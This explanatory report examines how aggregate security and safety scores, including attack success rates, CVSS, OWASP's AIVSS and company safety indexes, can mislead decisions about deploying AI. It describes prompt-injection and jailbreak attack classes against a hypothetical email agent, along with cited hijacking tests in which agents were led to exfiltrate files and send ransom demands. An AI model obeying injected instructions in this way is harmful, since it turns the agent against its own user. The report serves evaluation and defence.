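# How aggregate security and safety scores can mislead decisions about AI deployment

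## What an aggregate score is and how it enters a deployment decision

An aggregate score is one number, grade or level computed from several test results or judgements about an AI system. Developers, buyers and governments use such scores to compare systems and to decide whether to deploy one. Some scores concern safety and others security, and engineers distinguish between the two. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety as preventing a system from harming the people and things around it, and security as preventing hostile outsiders or conditions from harming the system. AI agents are programs in which a language model acts on a user's behalf, for example by sending messages or editing files. Safety and security overlap in agents because an outsider who gains control of one can use it to harm its user.

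### From a list of attacks to three success rates

Suppose a company wants to give its staff an email agent that reads incoming mail, opens attachments, follows links and sends replies. *Control at Stake* (2025) counts email agents among the widely used kinds of agent app, and describes an attack in which an outsider's email overrides the agent's original instructions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains why such attacks can work. An agent's language model generally receives its developer's instructions and the outside material as a single input, so a sentence in an email can pass for a command. Hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, in order to make it act against its user, is called prompt injection.

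The company's security team starts by listing attack classes. An attack class is a group of attacks that work in a similar way or enter by a similar route, and the team comes up with five:

- instructions in the text of an incoming email
- instructions inside an attachment
- instructions on a web page that the agent opens from a link
- instructions that an attacker plants in the agent's saved notes, to take effect days later
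- jailbreaks, meaning inputs that someone (here a member of staff) writes to make the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse

Each class on this list has its own surface, meaning a place where an AI system receives outside input: the inbox, the attached file, the browser, the notes or the chat window. A class can also span several surfaces. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026), a test for agents that read screens and documents, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal (a destructive action, extra privileges or leaked data) and adapts each goal to web pages, desktops, mobile phones, documents and video.

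The list leaves out every attack that nobody on the team thought of. It also ties the assessment to one use of the agent. Khlaaf argues that this is appropriate, and that an assessment makes sense only for a stated set of operating conditions. She compares it to assessing a self-driving system, which is not necessarily safe on city streets or in storms just because it is safe on a highway in clear weather. If the company later connects its email agent to the payroll system, the old list no longer describes the agent in use.

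The team has time to test three of the five classes, and picks email text, attachments and jailbreaks. This choice determines the test's coverage, which is the set of attack classes, surfaces and conditions it includes out of those that matter for the deployment. One condition that is easy to forget is whether attackers can adapt. The team runs a static test, with a fixed set of attacks prepared in advance. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge built around a simulated email assistant, used adaptive attackers, who knew which defences they faced and could rework their emails to get past them. A static test of email text and an adaptive one cover the same class and surface under different conditions. The team's test therefore provides no information about the browser or the saved notes, or about how the agent would fare against someone who keeps adjusting their attacks.

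The team makes 200 attempts in each of its three classes and records the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack class | Attempts | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email text | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Attachments | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Jailbreaks | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Linked web pages | 0 | – | unknown |
| Saved notes | 0 | – | unknown |

An attack success rate depends on how it was measured, including how many attempts were allowed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The higher rate came from sampling 392 responses to each harmful request and keeping the most promising one, and the lower from a single response. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time will work at least once in about 98% of cases.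 The same arithmetic applies to the email agent. If every malicious email had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who sent 25 of them would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. When CAISI tried to hijack agents running on an Anthropic model from October 2024, the average success rate over five tasks rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25.

A person or program must also judge what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. If the judge makes more false alarms than missed failures on one system, and the reverse on the other, the measured failure rates average 60% and 46%. Partial successes also have to be scored. *MMA-SafetyBench* gives its top score to an attack that produces the output the attacker wanted, and a middle score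 to one that only disrupts the agent's behaviour, for instance by making it abandon the user's task. Its attack success rate includes only attacks with the top score. Readers can't tell which of these choices lie behind the company's 2% unless the team writes them down next to it.

The rate also leaves out severity, which is how bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it, regardless of how likely that is. One of CAISI's five tasks was to make the agent send a harmless email to a stranger. Success at that task counts the same as success at another, which was to make the agent email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand.

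Risk is harm weighted by its likelihood in a particular deployment. The attachment flaw is equally severe at two firms with equally sensitive mail, but the risk is higher at a firm whose staff open strangers' attachments all day than at one whose mail server strips most of them out. An attack success rate gives only part of the likelihood, because it leaves out how often anyone will try the attack. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows by calculation that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in implied risk once an estimate of how common the harmful situations are is included.

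### From three rates to one number, and from the number to a decision

The company's managers have said they will release the agent if its score is below 10%. (AI developers also set thresholds in their published safety frameworks, but these are usually more complex.) The team therefore needs a single score, and there are three common ways to calculate it.

| Way of combining | Calculation | Score | Below 10%? |
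|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (2 + 30 + 4) ÷ 3 | 12% | No |
| Weighted sum | 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.3 × 4 | 5.4% | Yes |
| Worst result | highest of 2, 30 and 4 | 30% | No |

The weights in the second row are the team's guess at how real attacks will divide: 60% through email text, 10% through attachments and 30% through jailbreaks. Another team might have weighted by severity and given attachments the largest share. The average and the weighted sum are forms of compensatory aggregation, in which a good result on one part offsets a bad result on another. The worst-result rule allows no offsetting, and it ignores every result except the worst.

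The company has chosen the weighted sum, so its score is 5.4%. This score doesn't show the separate rates. An agent that failed 5.4% of the time in each of the three classes would get the same score. The score also depends on the team's guess about the mix of attacks, which a reader cannot see from the score alone.

The two untested classes never entered the calculation, so the score would be 5.4% whether web-page attacks always failed or always worked. If an analyst had entered zeros for the untested classes and averaged all five, the result would have been 7.2%, under the threshold, although even the meaning of a measured zero is disputed. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, has an explicit rule for empty cells. It computes a weighted sum of three scores (whether the agent prevented the harm, whether it recognised the danger and whether it still did its job). When one of these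 has no meaning for a given task, its weight is set to zero and the remaining weights determine the result. That rule is for parts that do not apply, but the company's calculation treats its missing classes the same way even though they do apply.

Real scoring schemes often mix the methods. *AgentAudit* (2026) gives an agent ten scores and combines them into a weighted total out of 100, where higher is better. It caps that total at 30 if any one of the scores for security, faithful use of tools or keeping to the expected execution path is 29.9 or lower. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) avoids choosing between the mean and the highest risk score by reporting both for each of 22 threats to a working agent.

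The last step, comparing the score with the threshold, discards the most information. The weighted score of 5.4% becomes a "yes", as a score of 0.1% or 9.9% would have, and the manager who signs the release may see only that answer.

Averages and weighted sums also rely on fixed distances between the values they combine. "Cold, mild, warm, hot" is an ordinal scale, which ranks days without fixing the distance between ranks. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which the step from 10 to 15 is the same size as the step from 25 to 30, so it makes sense to average a week's temperatures in degrees. To average "cold" and "hot", one must first assign them numbers, and the result depends on the numbers chosen.

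Attack success rates are fractions, so they can be averaged, though equal differences in the rate need not mean equal differences in harm. Averaging severity ratings from 1 to 5 or letter grades is harder to justify. Yu and colleagues note that safety benchmarks often use such scales without showing that neighbouring levels stand for comparable amounts of harm. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranks the safeguards of four leading models and also estimates what an attacker would have to spend to break each one reliably. The estimates give some idea of how far apart the models are, which the ranking alone does not. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave way for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

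### What the score describes, and who reads it

The email agent's score of 5.4% describes one system in one company. Other scores describe smaller or larger things, and it is easy to mistakenly apply a score to something it doesn't describe.

The smallest thing that gets a score is a single flaw. Security teams usually have more flaws than they have time to fix, so they use these scores to decide which to fix first. The best-known scheme is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and AIVSS extends the approach to AI.

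Scores for a whole model mostly serve people choosing between models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one on 1 December 2026. The index draws on five evaluations and combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving refusals more weight. If it counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first. The index starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves areas such as data protection, deception and bias to later versions.

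MLCommons, an industry consortium, instead gives grades from Poor to Excellent across twelve categories of hazard. It offers this benchmark, AILuminate, to developers, purchasers, standards bodies and policymakers. Most of the grades are relative, so a system graded "Good" produces between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as a reference system. The safety test consists of single question-and-answer exchanges, so it leaves out harms that need a longer conversation. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* breaks the overall grade down by hazard and tells readers not to rely on the benchmark alone.

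A deployed system includes more than its model. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* distinguishes the bare model from the AI system, which may add moderation filters and other guardrails, and AILuminate can grade either. An agent also adds tools and permissions. The model inside the invented email agent might earn an excellent grade for its answers in conversation, but that grade would not reflect the attachment problem, because the test included no attachments. Agent-level scores, like those of *AgentAudit*, are mainly useful to the developers who build an agent and the security staff who must approve it.

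Scores for a whole company are broader still. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked seven experts to give nine AI companies letter grades in up to six domains, including risk assessment, governance and current harms. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, then averaged them over the reviewers and then over the domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. This conversion treats ranks as quantities. By the convention of American schools, the step from B+ to A- is worth 0.4 and the step from A- to A is worth 0.3. A buyer might consult such a grade when choosing a supplier, or a legislator when asking how the industry behaves. The grade doesn't certify a product, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns against taking it as evidence of how safely individual models perform in production.

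Regulators may soon depend more directly on test results. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before the US Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. It also reports that the White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Like the managers with the email agent, an official deciding whether to block a model would have to turn many test results into a yes or a no.

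One view is that a common number is worth using despite its faults, because people who must rank many flaws or compare many systems need a shared scale. Another is that decision categories should replace the number, sorting each case directly into an action such as releasing the system, restricting it or holding it back. The third is that the number should stay, but whoever publishes it should include a record of what the test covered.

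## The case for one common number

The case for a common score starts with the number of software flaws. In CyberScoop's *Infosec pros*, Pete Allor of the software company Red Hat says the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's public catalogue, had only 11 analysts for 20,000 to 40,000 flaws a year, even before it lost funding. That is roughly seven to fifteen flaws per analyst every working day. The companies that have to install the fixes also fall behind. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* reports that organisations repair about 15% of their open flaws in a month. With such a backlog, a rough ranking available now is more useful than a careful study that takes another year.

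Information about a flaw also has to pass from the researcher who finds it to the vendor that patches it, the database that lists it and the thousands of customers that decide how fast to act. If every vendor rated severity on its own scale, a customer with fifty suppliers would have fifty scales to reconcile. Cisco's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Q & A* credits CVSS with solving this problem of incompatible systems. CVSS was intended to do so from the start. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) recounts that a US government advisory council commissioned a group of experts in 2003 to design an open and simple scheme that would promote a common understanding of severity.

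Finally, defenders argue that outsiders can audit a published rule. CVSS is maintained by a non-profit, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). The *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* requires anyone who publishes a score to publish its vector too, the string of answers that produced it. A vendor who wants to play down a flaw then has to publish a wrong answer to a specific question.

### How CVSS scores a software flaw

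In version 3.1, released in 2019, an analyst rates each flaw on eight base metrics. Mell and colleagues list the number behind each answer.

| Base metric | What the analyst decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs preparation or extra knowledge | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
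| Privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether a victim must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether damage can cross a security boundary | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality | How much secrecy is lost | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity | How much trust in the data is lost | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
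| Availability | How much of the service is lost | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

Scope has no number of its own. It selects between two versions of the formula and raises two of the values for privileges. When scope is unchanged, the calculation is:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction
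- Base score = impact + exploitability, with a ceiling of 10, rounded up to the next tenth

A flaw scores 9.8 if anyone on the internet can exploit it without preparation, an account or a victim's help, and if it gives them total control of the system. That score comes from an impact of 5.87 and an exploitability of 3.89. If a victim must first open a file, exploitability drops to 2.84 and the score to 8.8. Scores from 9.0 count as Critical, from 7.0 as High, from 4.0 as Medium and anything lower as Low, so the answer to whether a victim must act moves the flaw from Critical to High. A customer who has the vector can see which answer lowered the score and dispute it.

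The constants are harder to dispute because they were fitted to expert judgement rather than derived from a theory. Mell and colleagues point out that the specification gives no reason for their values, or for a term raised to the fifteenth power in the version for changed scope. In 2014 and 2015 the maintainers took a set of real flaws, wrote a vector for each and used expert judgement to label its severity as Low, MedLow, MedHigh, High or Critical. Each label had a target range of scores. The maintainers hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each vector's score inside its range, and checked the result on some of the other vectors (there are 2,592 in all).

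None of the equations the mathematicians tried fitted every label, so the maintainers published an "acceptable deviation" of 0.5 points, the furthest that any hand-labelled flaw's score fell outside the range for its label. For example, a flaw that experts labelled High but the equation scored at 9.3 would be 0.4 points above the High range. Mell and colleagues later tested the equation against new judgements by twelve of the scheme's own experts and found an average gap of 0.13 points. The equation summarises what a group of specialists thought about severity, so anyone who uses it is relying on their opinion.

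FIRST released version 4.0 on 1 November 2023. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists the changes to the base metrics. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that must already hold on the target for the attack to work. The user interaction metric now distinguishes passive victims from active ones. Scope has been replaced by two sets of ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, one for the vulnerable system and one for any systems beyond it. These changes bring the number of base metrics to eleven.

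The maintainers also dropped the equation. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that they sorted some 15 million possible vectors (counting the optional metrics) into 270 groups, then ordered the groups using experts' comparisons. Analysts now find the score in a lookup table. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*, from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the table in terms of six sets of equivalent answers. Small adjustments separate the vectors within a group, and the maintainers intended these adjustments to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking. This method makes it clearer than the old equation did that the score starts as a ranking and the decimals are added afterwards.

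Version 4.0 also labels scores by what went into them. CVSS-B is the base score alone, while CVSS-BTE adds the current threat (such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw) and the user's own environment. The base score describes a worst case without reference to any particular system, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding threat and environment data. FIRST says the base score measures severity, not risk. Bitsight's *CVSS Is a Little Bit of Risk*, which also defends the score, argues that it does measure risk, only noisily.

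### What practitioners say in its defence

Sasha Romanosky, a RAND Corporation researcher who helped create CVSS, told CyberScoop that it captures the properties of flaws systematically. He conceded that critics find the equations baffling, but said that any conversion from qualities to numbers will be imperfect. He added that governments and companies have adopted CVSS as a standard, and that in 25 or 30 years he had yet to see anyone come up with something better.

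Allor blames users. He said NVD analysts with little information about a flaw assume the worst to be safe. Regulators and auditors then put what he called "blind faith" in that score, treating it as immutable and ordering companies to fix everything above some level. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco also thinks most complaints come from people who use CVSS as a complete solution. He would treat it as one tool among several, but said he had never seen a successful programme for managing flaws that left out the base score.

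Jeff Williams of Contrast Security, a security company, called weeks spent on precise scores a fool's errand. He would instead estimate the risk roughly and fix whatever passes a level the organisation cares about, so he still defended a common number, though a much rougher one.

Romanosky himself gives the best reason not to rely on severity alone, which is that attackers did not always exploit the flaws with the highest scores. He helped develop a second number, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw. Allor likes EPSS but says it works well for Microsoft and Adobe products and doesn't cover routers or open-source software. In May 2024, Inside Cybersecurity's *RAND researcher launches project on scoring and patching vulnerabilities by companies* quoted Romanosky on the "really simple strategies of severity" that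 companies still used, which his new project would try to improve.

Some of these advocates are not neutral. Romanosky helped build both scores, and Allor sat on FIRST's board when it set up the EPSS group. The advocates argue from wide adoption and the lack of a better alternative, and none of them offers figures showing that companies that rank by CVSS suffer fewer attacks. They make a persuasive case for using the number as a shared first description of a flaw, but their case does not support auditors who turn the base score into a deadline, as Allor acknowledges.

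### A score for flaws in AI agents

A CVSS base score stays the same whichever company runs the flawed software. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, wants a score for AI agents that rises with what the agent can do, so its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds an uplift for the agent's capabilities to the CVSS v4.0 base score. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026.

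The assessor first rates ten factors. Each gets 0 if the agent lacks the characteristic, 1 if the agent fully has it, and 0.5 for anything in between.

| Factor | Rated 0 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | No tools, or read-only ones | Broad, powerful tools |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain-language prompts drive its actions |
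| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Acts on many signals from its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary widely behind weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Full record of its decisions | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory that lasts across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on other roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents |
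| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its tools or write and run code |

The ratings add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10, and two formulas do the rest:

- Uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- Score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the gap between the base score and the maximum of 10. The factor sum determines how much of that gap the uplift fills. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones validated under realistic conditions.

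Both defaults are pessimistic. An assessor who knows nothing about exploits uses 0.97, on the grounds that an attack on an agent is often just ordinary text and that attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack. An assessor who cannot demonstrate effective protections uses 1.00. The floor is 0.67 because the designers judged that no protection removes all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. OWASP calls this value provisional. The designers chose it by consensus and plan to adjust it once organisations report how well protections work in practice.

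### Why technical severity counts for little in an autonomous agent

Suppose an agent rates 1 on eight factors and 0.5 on the other two, for a factor sum of 9. It has no effective protections, and its assessor finds two flaws, one rated trivial under CVSS and the other rated Critical.

| Step | Minor flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Base score | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Room left below 10 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Uplift (room × 0.9 × 0.97) | 6.984 | 0.873 |
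| Base plus uplift | 8.984 | 9.873 |
| AIVSS score | 9.0, Critical | 9.9, Critical |

A gap of seven points has shrunk to 0.9, and both flaws are in the top band, the minor one only because of rounding. With these settings, the score before rounding is 8.73 + 0.127 × base. The agent's capabilities contribute 8.73 points whatever the flaw, and each point of technical severity adds about an eighth of a point. Any flaw in this agent with a base score of 1.8 or more is therefore rated Critical. If the factor sum were 10 and attacks were already under way, the base score would have no effect and every unmitigated flaw would score 10.

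OWASP wants capabilities to count heavily, and illustrates why with SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database. A SQL injection flaw with a base score of 8.0 is dangerous in a passive reporting tool. OWASP calls the same flaw catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the results to a competitor. OWASP also concludes that where the uplift is much larger than the base score, the company should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the flaw alone will barely lower the score. For the minor flaw above, cutting the factor sum from 9 to 4 would lower the score from 9.0 to 5.1. The severe flaw would still score 9.4 after the same cut.

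The reasoning is sound where the base score leaves out what the agent can reach. But OWASP also tells assessors to include every system within the agent's reach when they rate impact in CVSS v4.0, so the same tool access can raise both the base score and the uplift. This happens in one of OWASP's ten worked examples, where an attacker plants instructions in an agent with access to internal development tools. Those connections count towards both the high impact beyond the agent and the top ratings for tools and multi-agent work. In another example, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, and a factor sum of 6.5 raises it to 7.1, or High, although the assistant has no relevant tools and the harm is still inaccurate answers.

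Across the ten examples, the CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and fall into all four bands. The AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks and assumed no mitigation in any of them, so scores in a real backlog would probably be more spread out. Still, a team using AIVSS to decide what to fix first would get little help from a list where most items are Critical.

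The strength of this effect depends partly on how assessors read the factors. The rubric describes characteristics of the agent, which would give every flaw in one agent the same factor sum. The worked examples instead rate each factor by its relevance to the attack. For a poisoned software library, the language factor is rated 0 because the attack works through code. On that reading, two flaws in the same agent can have different sums, which can even reverse their ranking. In OWASP's examples, a failure that cascades between agents has a lower base score than an impersonation attack (7.1 against 7.4) but a higher final score (9.4 against 9.3).

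The threat multiplier's pessimistic default also causes much of the compression. If both flaws in the table were only theoretical, they would score 5.6 and 9.5, which is far enough apart to be useful.

The mitigation factor affects the final band even more. It multiplies the whole score, so a flaw with partial protections can score at most 8.3, and one with strong protections at most 6.7. Only a flaw with weak or absent protections can therefore be Critical. In the agent with a factor sum of 9, every flaw is High with partial protections and Medium with strong ones, whatever its base score. The base score is a floor under the final score, as OWASP describes it, only when there is no mitigation. With strong protections, the severe flaw drops from a base score of 9.0 to a final score of 6.6. An auditor should check the evidence for the mitigation rating first.

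OWASP warns against averaging scores across findings, because the scale is ordinal. It also advises readers to use the band and ignore the decimals within it, so 9.4 and 9.7 call for the same priority. A difference that crosses a band boundary, such as 6.8 versus 7.2, still counts.

These instructions are sensible, but the method fits them poorly. The formula uses a CVSS score, which began as an expert ranking, in subtraction and multiplication, and it adds ten ratings on a three-step scale as if every step were equal. Moving from no memory to session memory counts as much as moving from actions in a sandbox to actions in a live system. The severity boundaries also mean that decimals still matter somewhat, since the minor flaw reached Critical on a raw score of 8.984.

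OWASP's guide has a committee combine the scores with qualitative judgement, so the number alone doesn't decide a release. The committee classes each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk, which determines how much testing and approval it needs. Material changes to the agent, such as a new tool or memory store, trigger a fresh assessment. The project is also preparing a version of SSVC, a decision-tree method, for use alongside the score.

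### What else buyers are offered

CVSS has the advantage that almost everyone uses it. No score for AI is as widely used yet, so a buyer can easily end up with several numbers that don't convert into one another.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a composite score from 0 to 1. It sorts more than 1,200 reported AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities and gives each group a likelihood from 0 to 5, based mostly on how often it appeared, and an impact on a similar scale. A curve converts the product of the two into a severity value between 0 and 1, which makes up 35% of the score. The other 65% comes from five ratings of the deployment: its social sensitivity, the regulatory oversight it faces, its technical exposure, its public reach and the risk left after safeguards. Unlike CVSS and AIVSS, *CORTEX* also runs a simulation that varies the inputs 10,000 times to show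 how far the score might move.

For a general-purpose public chatbot, prompt injection scores 0.756. Two groups with a likelihood of zero still score 0.438, because the deployment ratings add that much to every flaw's score. As in AIVSS, the setting can outweigh the flaw, but here it leaves the gaps between flaws unchanged. Muhammad and colleagues also want severity to rise disproportionately for the worst combinations of likelihood and impact, but the curve flattens towards the top. Raising the product of the two from 5 to 10 adds 0.248 to severity, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041.

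Security companies sell composites too. Snyk's *AI Model Risk Intelligence* (2026) describes a score from 0 to 1,000, where lower is better, that multiplies a model's attack success rate by the damage the attacker's goal would do. AIVSS doesn't include a measured success rate, so in this respect Snyk's score is closer to the evidence. Multiplication also means that a catastrophic attack adds less to the score if it rarely succeeds, which Snyk presents as a merit. An attack that succeeds once in a hundred attempts and does a hundred units of damage would rate the same as one that always succeeds and does one unit. Snyk breaks the total down by the attacker's goal and by whether the attack is direct or hidden in material the agent reads. Customers can set thresholds that block a model from sensitive uses.

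A result from another vendor, Reco, shows why a buyer would want such a breakdown. *Inside Claude Fable 5* (Alfasi, 2026) reports an overall risk of 0.044 for Anthropic's model after 431 simulated attacks on ten kinds of business agent. That figure matches the plain average of five risk categories, all rated low, and made the model the second-safest Reco had tested. But one of the ten agents, which compiled weekly digests, scored 0.42. A company planning to use the model for weekly digests would have needed to know that score.

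## The case for decision categories instead of a number

A security team that learns of a flaw can patch it immediately, patch it during routine maintenance or leave it alone. The team can't tell from a score of 7.4 which to do. Spring, Hatleback, Householder, Manion and Shick, of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (the parent of CERT/CC), argued in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) and *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021) that CVSS needs an overhaul or a replacement. They object that companies treat severity as risk, that nobody has justified the scoring equation, which treats ranked labels as quantities, and that the score leaves out context. Several of them later designed a replacement whose output is an action instead of a score.

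### Severity used as if it were risk

Art Manion also sat on the committee that maintains CVSS. He says in TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* that people take the free base score and stop thinking, without adding the threat and environment data that FIRST recommends.

Adding data about the current threat and the environment can change CVSS scores a lot. *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017) shows how CERT/CC's scores changed under version 2 of CVSS, which had three bands. On base scores alone, 47% of the flaws were High and 8% were Low. After analysts added the data, 8% were High and 62% were Low. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 196 people who score flaws with CVSS. Of these, 59% use it to decide what to fix first, but only 55% use these optional adjustments at work.

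Base scores can also be too low. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read the memory of web servers, got a base score of 5.0 under version 2 and 7.5 under version 3.

In the thread *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019) on the Dailydave security mailing list, one poster responds to the 2018 paper by blaming users, as Allor and Gamblin do, and calls the misuse "a vulnerability management 101 problem". Manion partly agrees, since he considers the CVSS documentation clear. This argument absolves the designers, but it doesn't help a customer whose supplier, auditor and scanner all use the base score.

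### Ranked labels treated as quantities

Critics object first that the CVSS version 3 equation does arithmetic on ordinal answers. As a place to attack from, "network" ranks above "adjacent network", which ranks above "local", but the ranking doesn't show by how much. The equation assigns these answers 0.85, 0.62 and 0.55, then multiplies the chosen value by others. According to Mell and colleagues' summary of the criticism, the equation also fixes the relative weight of unrelated questions, such as how hard an attack is and how much confidentiality is lost.

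Scores can depend heavily on these exchange rates, as two flaws illustrate. Both are easy to exploit, require no action by the victim and give the attacker total control of the system. The first can be exploited only from the same local network but requires no account. The second can be exploited from anywhere on the internet but requires an ordinary user account. Both score 8.8 because the formula multiplies the values for network access and account requirements, which are 0.62 and 0.85 for the first flaw and 0.85 and 0.62 for the second. If the designers had given "adjacent network" a value of 0.70 instead of 0.62, the answers would have ranked in the same order, but the first flaw would have scored 9.1 and become Critical. The specification includes no reason for its values, and Manion told TechTarget that even the committee had not written down its reasoning very well.

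*Modifying CVSS for ICS and Other Meaningful Uses* (Manion, 2019) makes the point with a parody formula that turns any CVSS score into 11, on a scale that stops at 10. The formula rounds the score, doubles it, adds 9, subtracts 3, halves the result, subtracts the rounded score and adds 8.

Manion also objected that one equation cannot suit every context. The operator of a safety-critical machine may care far more about keeping it running than about keeping its data secret, and Manion said the equation fixes that balance. This is true of the base score but overstated for CVSS as a whole, because the optional environmental metrics let a company set how much secrecy, integrity and availability matter to it. Wunder and colleagues report a stronger example from the 2021 paper: the version 3 metrics could not account for harm to human life, even when the flaw was in a medical device.

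### What twelve experts' rankings settle

Mell and colleagues concede that such arithmetic is invalid in most cases and that the process behind the formula was opaque. But they argue that a company mostly wants to know which flaws are worse than others, and that an unexplained equation is acceptable if it ranks flaws correctly. Jonathan Spring, the lead author of the critique, co-authored their study and was one of its twelve experts.

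The study tested the ranking directly. The experts, all from the CVSS committee, compared 66 vectors that together covered 90% of the flaws in the US database. A program showed them two vectors at a time, and they judged whether the two were equal or one was worse or much worse. The researchers asked them to use their own opinion and ignore the existing scores. The task took three and a half hours on average.

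A voting procedure then merged the twelve rankings into one with 16 tiers. The experts gave no scores, so the researchers found the scores that fit the merged ranking while staying as close as possible to CVSS's own. The CVSS scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Only one of the 66 vectors was in the wrong severity band. Its CVSS score was 6.8 (Medium), but the score fitted to the ranking was 7.2 (High).

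Agreement between individual experts was much weaker. Two experts disagreed on 22.5% of pairs on average, and on 14.4% they ranked the two vectors in opposite orders. One expert, who had finished in 43 minutes, repeated the task and differed from the first attempt on 27.9% of pairs. The voting procedure removed much of this disagreement by counting two opposing votes as one vote for a tie. That is a reasonable way to find a group's opinion, but it means the 0.13 applies to the committee as a whole and doesn't show how reliable a single analyst would be.

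The study shows that the version 3 equation reproduces its makers' collective judgement of common flaws. It did not test the other 2,430 vectors with a score above zero. It also had no data on attacks or losses, so it cannot show whether the experts' judgement predicts harm. A company deciding what to patch tonight needs to predict which flaws will be exploited. Romanosky points out that a high score does not predict exploitation, as do Spring, Householder and colleagues in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2021), citing earlier work by Allodi and Massacci.

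### Different answers about the same flaw

Mell's experts worked from completed vectors, but an analyst in a company must first fill in the vector from a description of the flaw. Even an equation that ranks vectors perfectly cannot correct a mistake made in that step.

Wunder and colleagues tested this step. Each of their 196 participants scored four flaws under version 3.1, and the results were poor on several metrics:

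- For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% said the attack came over the network and 30% said it was local.
- For a flaw that plants malicious code in a web page, 58% said a victim had to do something. Official guidance says that visiting the page counts.
- For all five flaws on which the researchers examined scope, about 60% chose one answer and 40% the other. One participant said that asking ten people would produce "10 coin tosses".

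Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read the documents. One participant admitted to choosing "physical" as the attack vector to get a low score, when the score is supposed to follow from the choice of attack vector.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had scored before, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity rating. Overall, 51 of the 118 ratings changed (43%). Half of the repeated cases were weaknesses that some participants thought CVSS should not cover, such as a server that reveals its software version. Excluding those cases, the share was almost the same, with 25 of 59 ratings changed (42%).

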